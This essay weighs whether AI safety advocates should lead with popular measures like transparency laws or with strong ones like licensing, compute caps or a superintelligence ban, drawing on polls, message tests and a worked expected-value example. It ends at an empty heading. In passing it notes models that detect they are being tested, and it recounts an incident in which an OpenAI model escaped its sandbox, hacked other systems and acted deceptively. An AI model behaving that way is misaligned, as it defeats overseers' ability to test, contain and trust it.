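# Popular or high-impact: choosing which AI safety policies to push

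## The choice advocates face

AI safety policies are laws and rules meant to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, such as a crippling cyberattack, a biological weapon, or a system that escapes its operators' control. Advocates for these policies range from small nonprofits to members of Congress, and they have far more proposals to choose from than they can pursue. In 2025, US state lawmakers alone introduced over 1,200 AI bills on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI and enacted almost 150 of them, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026).

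A small advocacy organisation with one legislative year ahead of it might have enough money, staff time and goodwill among legislators for one proper campaign, or perhaps two in a row. It could push for a transparency law, which would make the developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) publish safety plans and report incidents. Or it could push for a bill that would require official approval for such models and cap the computing power behind them. The transparency law looks easier to pass, but the approval bill looks as if it would do more.

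### The range of measures

Proposals range from letting outsiders see what developers are doing to letting a government stop them. Transparency laws, the lightest kind, do not prevent anyone from building or releasing a model. They reduce harm indirectly, by letting regulators and journalists hold a company to its published plan and by alerting legislators to alarming incidents that might have stayed inside the company. The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, rates this as a minor gain because most frontier developers already publish such plans and will drop them when they become inconvenient. Whistleblower protection, which bars companies from punishing staff who report dangers, also exposes hidden problems, and it does not depend on the company's own account.

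Liability makes developers legally responsible for paying for harm their AI systems cause, which gives them a financial reason to take care beforehand. US courts judge negligence by "reasonable practice", according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), so voluntary safety standards already carry some legal force. Outsiders can apply that test only if developers document how they manage risk, so liability depends partly on disclosure. The incentive is weakest for the worst harms, since no company can pay damages larger than its assets. Ball (2025) would give developers protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models in exchange for voluntary certification by private bodies under government oversight.

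Mandatory testing requires a developer to have a model checked for dangerous abilities, usually before release, when it can still be fixed or withheld. A 2025 Senate bill would have the Department of Energy test any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not comply, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*. Testing only finds problems, so someone still has to make the model safe. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* also points out that testing fails when a model detects that it is being tested.

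A compute limit caps the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model. The most capable models take large amounts of computing power, and the chips and buildings are hard to hide, so a cap could hold back the development of dangerous abilities. A related bill came before Congress in March 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presented the bill's ban on new AI data centers as a pause on AI development. The bill's outline, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), covers any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as those that draw more than 20 megawatts at peak and use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The ban would restrict the overall supply of computing power but not the size of any one training run.

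Licensing means that a developer needs official approval before training or releasing a model. The developer has to make the case for going ahead, so a regulator can stop a model without proving that it is dangerous. A pause is a temporary halt to building more capable AI, usually until developers or governments have met some safety condition, which gives research and rules time to catch up. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, combines the two. It would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also ban superintelligence outright, defining it to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison. According to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission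 to Train AI Models*, the agency in the House version would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and could change what counts as "advanced" as the technology improves.

### Impact, popularity and salience

Impact means how much a measure would reduce serious harm from advanced AI if legislators adopted it and regulators enforced it. Nobody can observe this in advance, and experts disagree on how to rank the measures. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists to assess 11 categories of measure over three rounds in early 2025. The panel thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors ranked last. The specialists were judging feasibility as well as desirability,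 so a low rank may reflect doubt that Congress would act as much as doubt that the measure would work. The ranking therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the usual assumption that stricter measures do more.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts how effective they thought 27 safeguards would be. The experts rated outside scrutiny, early evaluation and transparency highly. This gives some support to light measures, although outside scrutiny can mean anything from a published report to an audit with the power to delay a release. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* welcomes weak rules but calls strong ones "a lot better", while admitting that its arguments are far from definitive.

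Some of this disagreement is about how great the danger is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly this decade and at 2% if it advances slowly. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The two panels answered different questions, so the figures do not directly contradict each other, but an advocate who starts from the second set will put a much higher value on a licensing bill, and on getting it soon.

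Popularity is easier to measure than impact. It is the share of people who tell a pollster they support a policy. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. That figure does not measure how much those voters care about the issue.

A single approval figure doesn't show how strongly people feel. The same survey asked whether people felt more excited or more concerned about AI, and 56% chose concern. Of all voters, 34% were "mostly" concerned and 22% "somewhat" concerned, while just 5% were "mostly" excited. The concerned group is therefore larger than the excited group, and its members tend to feel more strongly.

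Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds and affects how they vote or act, as distinct from which side they take. A person can feel strongly about AI when a pollster brings it up but not think about it when voting. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in July to name the country's most important problem in their own words, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that fell under advancing computers and technology, against 28% for government and poor leadership. (Some worry about AI may sit under other headings, such as jobs.) At the November midterms, the top issues were the economy, which about four in ten voters named, and the state of democracy, which about three in ten named, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Salience matters because it affects who decides. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that elites and institutions settle the outcome of low-salience issues more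 than any popular mandate does.

Popularity and impact together give four combinations, and the AI Policy Institute's June survey has a plausible example of each:

| | Weak measure | Strong measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Popular** | Whistleblower protection: 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans in favour | Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems: 86% agree |
| **Unpopular** | Voluntary government review of top models: 22%, against 65% for required review | Ban on systems more powerful than today's: 21%, against 66% for mandatory standards |

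The assumption that popular policies are weak needs testing, because debate about strategy tends to consider only popular, weak policies and unpopular, strong ones. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The proposal is much stronger than a reporting rule, and it has sponsors in both parties. The ban isn't simply unpopular either. Both results for it come from forced choices, poll questions that make people pick between two named options, and the ban won 63% to 17% when the only alternative the AI Policy Institute offered was no regulation.

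There is equally good reason for caution about the off switch, because the survey question didn't include a mechanism or a cost. An off switch might mean controls on the specialised chips that frontier systems need, or access to a data center's power supply, so 86% agreement with the general idea doesn't measure support for whichever version ends up in a bill.

### A worked example with two bills

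In an invented example, an organisation can run only one campaign and must choose between two bills. Bill A, a transparency law, has a 50% chance of passing and would reduce harm by 2 units. Bill B, a licensing and compute-limit law, has a 5% chance of passing and would reduce harm by 20 units, which include everything bill A would do. The bills tie, because each has an expected harm reduction of 1 unit (0.5 × 2 for bill A and 0.05 × 20 for bill B).

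Now let it campaign for both, one after the other. If it starts with B, then 5% of the time it wins 20 units and has no further need of A. The other 95% of the time it turns to A and has an even chance of 2 units:

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.95

If it starts with A, half the time A fails and B keeps its 5% chance, which contributes 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.5. The other half of the time A passes, and B's chance may change. Call the new chance q. With probability q the organisation ends up with 20 units, and otherwise it keeps the 2 from A:

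0.5 + 0.5 × (20q + 2(1 − q)) = 1.5 + 9q

Advocates of sequencing hope that passing weaker measures first will make stronger ones easier to pass later. If A's passage raises B's chance of passing to 8%, starting with A is worth 2.22, better than 1.95. But a weak measure can also reduce support or pressure for a strong one, an effect called crowding out. If A's passage lowers B's chance to 2% because legislators feel they have dealt with AI, starting with A is worth only 1.68.

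The break-even point is 5%, B's original chance of passing, so the order makes no difference if neither campaign affects the other. The break-even point also doesn't depend on how much B is worth. The gap between the two orders is 0.5 × (q − 0.05) × 18, where 18 is the extra worth of B over A. If B were worth 200 units, the gap would be larger but have the same sign. Two advocates who strongly disagree about the impact of licensing can therefore agree on the order, provided they plan to push both bills and agree on how passing A changes B's chances. If they can run only one campaign, their disagreement about impact matters again.

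A failed campaign for B can also change A's chance. It might make A look moderate and raise its chance to 60%, which would make starting with B worth 1 + 0.95 × 0.6 × 2 = 2.14. Starting with A would then be better only if it raised B's chance above about 7%. Or the failed campaign might discredit the whole subject and cut A's chance to 40%, which would lower the value of starting with B to 1.76. Either result would be a radical flank effect, in which more extreme groups or demands raise or lower support for moderate ones.

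The example leaves out time, but delay reduces the worth of whichever bill comes second. The two bills here remain tied, because each alone is worth 1 unit. If one bill's chance of passing times its worth were larger, time pressure would favour starting with that bill. A bill's chances can also change. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, with a Democratic majority on the way, Wilkins found that it was gaining momentum, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests drafting ambitious rules now, so that they are ready if an accident or a startling new capability makes politicians pay attention.

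A state AI law may not last once it passes. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Such preemption, where a higher government's law bars lower ones from making their own rules on a subject, could wipe out a state transparency law that took years to win. But advocates could also have to accept preemption to get stronger federal rules.

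Reputation carries over from one campaign to the next. One commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety advocates took technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, partly succeeded, and in doing so created lasting Republican opposition on an issue that had been fairly neutral. This is one person's reading, but if it is right, even modest, technical proposals can lose advocates goodwill.

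Finally, the example has one organisation making every choice, while in practice different groups can push different bills at the same time. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* notes that a group devoted to strong measures gave up almost nothing by endorsing California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, both transparency laws, because no stronger bill was competing with them. The trade-off applies to staff and money, and a public endorsement takes little of either.

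Advocates have given three main answers. Some would lead with popular measures and build on what people already worry about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that this may be how catastrophic risk gets a hearing at all. Others would lead with the strongest measures, because they think weak ones cannot prevent the worst outcomes and there may be no time for a second round. A third group would keep technical measures out of public debate and leave them to officials and specialists, because public attention can turn an obscure rule into a partisan fight.

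## The case for leading with popular measures

The case for leading with popular measures starts from the premise that politicians act on what wins votes, and the 2026 midterms gave that premise good support. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about holding those companies to account. Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies ran just two ads that mentioned Big Tech. Campaigns usually test a message before they pay to air it, so the ads are some evidence of what the candidates' own polling found.

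*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. (This is consistent with the AP poll, since a voter can count AI as a major factor and still put the economy first.) *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, had already changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

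Politicians therefore have a reason to act on AI, but not necessarily on frontier models. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. The most common ads in Tech Oversight's count linked Big Tech and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. A politician elected on ads about electricity bills could keep their promises by making data centers pay for their own power, without regulating frontier models.

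Early wins should also bring allies, staff and credibility. A legislator who backs a child-safety law and keeps their seat is easier to approach again, and a regulator that hires people to read incident reports gains staff who understand the models. There is less evidence for this premise. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and whose affiliates support candidates in both parties, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But its organisers attribute the surge in donations to a backlash against the industry's election spending, so a powerful opponent seems to have attracted these donors more than any early win did.

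The next premise is that unpopular demands give opponents an easy target. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey much preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems, so an opponent can focus on the ban and look reasonable by comparison. Careless language can do the same damage as an unpopular bill. Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman has said he regrets the wording.

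Finally, a modest law that passes is better than a strong one that fails, but advocates have to choose before they know which bill will fail. In the worked example, the transparency law and the licensing law tied, but the licensing law would have been the better single campaign if its chance of passing had been 8% instead of 5%. So this argument supports leading with popular measures only if they are much more likely to pass. A more persuasive reason to start with a modest law is that legislators can amend it later, and adding a testing duty to a statute that already has a regulator is probably easier than starting from nothing.

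### Popular measures and popular frames

Advocates often conflate two versions of this strategy. The first is to push popular measures, such as testing, child-safety rules or whistleblower protection. A group might choose whistleblower protection, for example, because voters in both parties like it. The second is to keep strong aims but lead with popular concerns, such as jobs and children. A group might campaign for licensing by talking about lost jobs, whether or not the licensing bill itself is popular.

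The premises favour different versions. If politicians follow votes, the popular frame has the stronger case, because hardly anyone votes on whistleblower protection. The worry about easy targets favours the popular measure, because opponents will attack what is in the bill, however appealing its ads are. A popular measure may still pass and do too little, and a popular frame may draw attention to a different law.

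Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups from the summer of 2026, in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial to rate a pro-safety script as they listened. In the first round, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script's measures included Energy Department testing, incident reporting, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. Advocates may therefore be able to win support for fairly strong rules without convincing people that AI could cause a catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to the idea of "more regulation".

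The frame was harder to get right. The script opened with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turned to catastrophic risk. In the first round, it supported the second part with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

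Popular concerns alone, then, didn't lead these audiences to take catastrophic risk seriously, but a real event apparently did. The comparison is loose, though, because Engagious also made other changes between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped.

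### What the message tests measured

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a larger test of frames. On October 20 and 21, 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online to find out which messages would most motivate them to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (here, the risk that AI ends or permanently ruins human civilisation). Each question showed four messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each respondent answered 15 questions and so saw every message about three times on average. A message scored above zero if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

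Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children came second. The three messages about children also got the most consistent scores, so the exact wording seems to matter less for that theme. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and existential risk came last overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of six, so the abstract's claim that it was the worst theme in every demographic group is overstated.

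The researchers think the jobs theme did well because inflation and living costs had already made people anxious about work. Children's safety appeals to both parties, and people in focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to AI chatbots. As for existential risk, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers outside their own experience. The survey cannot confirm these explanations because it compared themes without testing why some did better than others. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed these theories from other fields and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

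The scores also compare the six themes only with each other, so they don't show whether any of them would move people to act. Extinction's last place therefore doesn't show that talking about it puts people off. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could change its average a lot. The mental health average was well below zero because of one line about an AI therapist, and would have been about zero without it.

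Respondents also only judged which messages were compelling, and people who find a message compelling may still not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured whether people signed real petitions, found that changing someone's mind and getting them to act appear to be separate processes. Jobs, the theme with the highest score, may produce less pressure on politicians than the score suggests, because people in the focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, listed the same problem as a possible failure of its own planned message tests.

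Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* comes closer to measuring votes. Blue Rose, a polling firm that works for Democrats, pooled survey experiments on more than 1,000 social-media-style videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and estimated how much each raised support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI raised support more than videos on other topics.

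In a sample script, the narrator warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years while corporations keep the profits. The narrator then promises a new job for anyone who loses one to AI, income protection up to $250,000, guaranteed healthcare and secure housing, with corporations and billionaires paying. Those promises would help people after AI had taken their jobs, but they wouldn't change how developers build or test models. The script also combines a threat, a villain and generous benefits, so if it succeeded, we couldn't tell how much of the effect came from AI.

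These tests are good evidence that a party can gain from talking about AI, even though AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in the firm's polling. But Blue Rose measured support for Democrats, so the tests are not evidence of support for an AI safety law. The firm even thinks too many conversations about AI dwell on regulation and policy specifics, which to voters is "missing the point".

### Why the movement might need ordinary people's concerns

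*The AI safety movement needs normies* addresses the problem that a message can test well but lack organised supporters to promote it. Transformer reported that a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By then, the industry's main super PAC network had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with larger groups. McCoy thinks Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

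McCoy also thinks the alliance would be natural. Jobs, surveillance, children and data centers are, in McCoy's view, "symptoms" of a small set of investors and executives gaining enormous power without being accountable to anyone. People who resent that are already part of the way to worrying about AI that nobody controls. Sherman says, more practically, that extinction is still the main concern but that advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

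Leading with popular measures works well against the concentration of power and less well against the technical danger. A company could treat its workers and neighbours fairly, answer to a public board, and still train a model that it cannot control. Someone who joined the movement over layoffs would have little reason to notice that danger.

### Would such a coalition ask for rules on frontier models?

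The main objection is that a coalition built on popular measures might never push for high-impact ones. People join a coalition for their own reasons, and parents who win an age limit on chatbots may feel they have finished. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects a populist movement to end up dropping existential risk.

The Alliance for a Better Future grew out of earlier fights over online child safety, has the Heritage Foundation and other conservative groups on its policy council, and expected to spend at least eight figures in 2026, according to Macias (2026), in *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*. At its launch, its chief executive, Janet Kelly, wanted policymakers to focus on children, workers and creators. That focus could lead the group to push for testing of all powerful models, or only for rules on chatbots for minors.

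An ally may also want something that sets the safety cause back. Public First Action's first ad supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, as Axios reported in *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Parts of the AI bill would appeal to worried voters. It would require quarterly reports on layoffs caused by AI and make data center operators pay for all their energy and water infrastructure, according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But Mike Davis, a supporter, praised the bill for carrying out President Trump's policy of preempting state rules, in a statement included in her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Advocates who back a bill like this for the sake of children or workers could help end state laws on frontier models.

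In reply, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that laws against narrow harms can serve as "scaffolding" for broader laws. Preventing another suicide linked to a chatbot might require testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, all of which regulators could later use against catastrophic risks. The paper compares this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single environmental agenda. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* draws a similar lesson from climate campaigners, who made a global problem tangible by tying it to traffic pollution. A blunter reply is that existential risk already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so people working on it have little to lose by joining a coalition.

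The researchers don't promise that popular measures will lead to broader regulation. They call the environmental comparison a heuristic and concede that campaigns could stall at age restrictions or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity. To avoid this, they recommend that campaigners present each harm as evidence that AI needs general rules and keep pushing after the first win.

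A lot depends on how legislators word the first law. A duty to test companion chatbots for conversations about self-harm wouldn't cover a model used only inside the company that developed it, and the people who run those tests may not know how to check whether a model can help build a biological weapon. A duty on everyone who develops highly capable models, with a regulator that can add new dangers to the required tests, would cover both internal models and biological weapons. Advocates who start with popular measures therefore need to care about legal definitions, which their allies may find tedious.

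How these coalitions behave after a win would be the best evidence. The objection would look much weaker if groups that had won a child-safety law then spent their own money and goodwill on a bill to test frontier models, but it would look right if they moved on to the next child-safety bill. Another test is whether Democrats in the new Congress who ran ads about AI vote for testing or licensing more often than Democrats who didn't. A survey experiment could give an earlier answer. Researchers could show people a message about jobs, children or catastrophe, or no message, then ask about a specific frontier bill and count how many write to their representative to support it. If the jobs message raised support for retraining schemes but not for the frontier bill, the popular message would be building support for the wrong law.

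## The case for leading with the strongest measures

Advocates who lead with a popular law risk winning that law but not the one that is needed. Some groups avoid that risk by asking from the start for the measure they think is necessary. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that is vastly more capable than humans.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, takes the starkest view. In September 2025 its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies can't choose which goals their AI systems end up pursuing, so a system much smarter than people could pursue goals incompatible with human survival, whichever country or company built it. MIRI has proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap the size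 of training runs and track AI chips to catch cheating.

PauseAI, a largely volunteer federation with groups in more than 15 countries, asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. It says it would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one turned up. ControlAI, which briefs legislators directly, has proposed that countries prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

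The demand with the widest backing is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, released on October 22, 2025. Signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon all signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

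The statement contains no threshold, agency or penalty, so people could sign it with very different laws in mind. The same is true of the institute's later declaration of AI priorities, which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders endorsed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that these new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

### Measures that leave the danger in place

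If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a transparency law would make a company publish its plan for building something that nobody can control. Incident reports help after small accidents, but the accident Yudkowsky and Soares fear would kill everyone, so no regulator could act on a report and nobody could sue under a liability law. Testing is more useful because it could reveal a problem while the system was still too weak to do much harm. But the company might not know how to fix the problem, and it could keep adjusting the model until the test no longer detected it.

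How convincing this argument is depends on the danger an advocate is worried about. Someone who mainly fears that a terrorist will use a chatbot to design a virus has good reason to like testing, since developers already know how to withhold a model or block some of its answers. So does someone who thinks only careful companies could build superintelligence safely. The argument is strongest for people who think no amount of care is enough with today's methods. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. That could justify a halt, but it leaves plenty of possible futures in which ordinary precautions matter.

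Even someone who thinks a transparency law is worthless in itself could want to pass it first. In the earlier example, suppose bill A, the transparency law, reduces harm by 0 units instead of 2. Starting with bill B, the licensing and compute-limit law, is worth 1 unit (0.05 × 20). Starting with A is worth 0.5 + 10q, where q is B's chance of passing once A is law. The break-even value of q is still 5%, so A should go first if it improves B's chances at all.

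### Whether there is time for a second campaign

Time pressure changes that result. Suppose there is an even chance that the first campaign is the only one, because by the end of it someone will have built a dangerous system or become too powerful to regulate. Starting with B is still worth 1 unit. Starting with A is now worth half as much, 0.25 + 5q, so to match that A would have to raise B's chance from 5% to 15%, which is a lot to expect of a disclosure rule.

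PauseAI also expects later campaigns to be harder. Governments are building AI into public services, infrastructure and defence, and a state that depends on a company's systems will be slower to act against that company. Politicians are beginning to take fixed positions, often because they expect AI to bring economic windfalls. The industry already has a strong lobby, and PauseAI expects companies to use more capable AI to shape public opinion.

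Short timelines are a problem for strong measures too, because a treaty needs a lot to go right. PauseAI lists five conditions:

- a public mandate that politicians can see
- agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible choice
- political will in several major powers
- a technical plan that is ready to use
- an organisation able to turn a sudden crisis into political action

If each had an independent 50% chance of arriving in time, all five would arrive about 3% of the time. The true chance could be much higher, since public pressure in one country makes agreement easier in the next. But PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and a treaty without China would leave one of the main competitors free to continue.

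PauseAI replies that so few people try to stop the race partly because they believe nobody can. It also expects a crisis to briefly make the politically impossible possible, but only for a movement that already exists. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes heart from the British abolitionists, who changed public opinion quickly even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. Changing the law took longer, and the abolitionists won the weaker measure first. Transformer points out that the act prohibiting the slave trade came two decades after the abolition committee was founded in 1787, and that slavery itself lasted about three decades more.

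### Saying what one believes

Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone but asks only for published safety plans may mislead the public about the danger. A voter could reasonably assume that frightened experts would ask for more. Soares has urged people who fear extinction to say so plainly, because listeners take a speaker's embarrassment as a sign that the worry isn't serious.

John Sherman, the campaigner who wants to reach the topic of extinction by "side roads", made a moral version of this argument in reply to Leicht's September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Sherman was furious at the idea that a small group in San Francisco should decide who gets to hear about a threat to their own children. Leicht answered that democratic engagement is important, and that the essay's target was organisers deliberately building a movement.

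An advocate who thinks a transparency law is inadequate can honestly support it but shouldn't call it adequate, and can add one sentence to a press release saying that a halt is necessary. An advocate who is unsure whether a halt is necessary can also mislead people by demanding one with complete confidence. PauseAI faces some of this tension, because it thinks a movement needs a single clear demand rather than a list of carefully qualified options.

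A clear demand can also go out of date. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Leicht argues that a movement built around a pause at that level, or around a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. PauseAI avoids this problem by not tying its demand to a particular model, but a treaty would eventually need a numerical threshold.

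### Policies without sponsors

Strong measures may also be neglected. If so, one more campaigner would add more by working on them than by joining a crowded campaign for transparency. In 2025 a veteran of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had drafted model legislation for Congress, made this argument about AI governance in general. By the veteran's count, the field had at least three researchers for every advocate and had left at least eleven policies "orphaned", meaning that researchers had proposed them but nobody had worked out the details and taken them to people with the power to act. The eleven included strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, as well as compulsory insurance and government monitoring of large computing clusters.

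The list also includes research grants, visas for AI researchers and voluntary industry standards, and it leaves out a halt to frontier AI, so it doesn't show that strong measures in particular lack sponsors. Transparency did have more support, with at least three bills in Congress. But neglect is a reason to adopt a policy only if the policy could work and pass, and advocates may have left some policies on the list alone because they judged that those policies couldn't work or couldn't pass. Sanders and other members of Congress have also since become official sponsors of the strongest measures.

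Somebody has to settle practical questions before a licensing law can pass, and it is better to do this early because a crisis would leave little time. When the Center for AI Policy showed its model bill to congressional offices, staff kept asking which department would run the proposed new office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was the obvious candidate but had no interest in enforcement, so the group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office.

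PauseAI thinks a lack of voter support is holding back the strongest measures. At its conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, under a hundredth of what Public First Action has raised. This makes its work look neglected, but it also makes PauseAI look far from winning the public support Bricmont asked for, as does the size of its largest protest, which drew 300 people.

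### Whether strong demands help moderate ones

A strong demand might be worth making even if it fails. Campaigners hope that calls for a ban will shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as reasonable, until licensing looks like a compromise.

The political progress on AI safety since a March 2023 letter called for a pause looks encouraging, but the order of events doesn't show that the letter caused what followed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* starts with that letter and a statement two months later that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government, and in November Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The paper concludes that a fringe concern became a mainstream political priority in under three years. Transformer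 counts Biden's order, which the Trump administration later rescinded, as a success for advocates who worked quietly inside government.

Research on the radical flank effect offers a better test. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people in total, on whether radicals help or hurt the moderates in their movement.

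Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The first group had either moderate or radical aims, and either moderate or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the moderate aim was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and the radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins, and the radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

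Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group in both experiments. In the climate experiment, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. In the animal rights experiment, it rose by a similar amount relative to the spread of answers, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more.

Radical aims did much less. In the climate experiment they changed average support for the moderates by about half a point, which could easily be due to chance. In the animal rights experiment they made people identify more with the moderates but didn't significantly raise support for them.

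Advocates of strong AI policies are mostly radical in their aims. PauseAI doesn't let members break the law, so its closest match in the experiments is a peaceful group with radical aims. In the climate experiment, support for the moderates was 70.2 after people read about such a group, compared with 68.4 after they read about a group that was moderate in every way. The animal rights experiment also found a small gap in the same direction. Both gaps favor the case for strong demands, but neither is large enough to rule out chance.

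Radical aims also reduced a group's own support in the animal rights experiment. That support averaged 2.53 with radical aims and 4.46 with moderate ones, a far larger difference than any gain to the moderates. An AI group that leads with a ban may therefore lose many of its own supporters without doing much for the groups that want licensing.

### Evidence from real protests and later experiments

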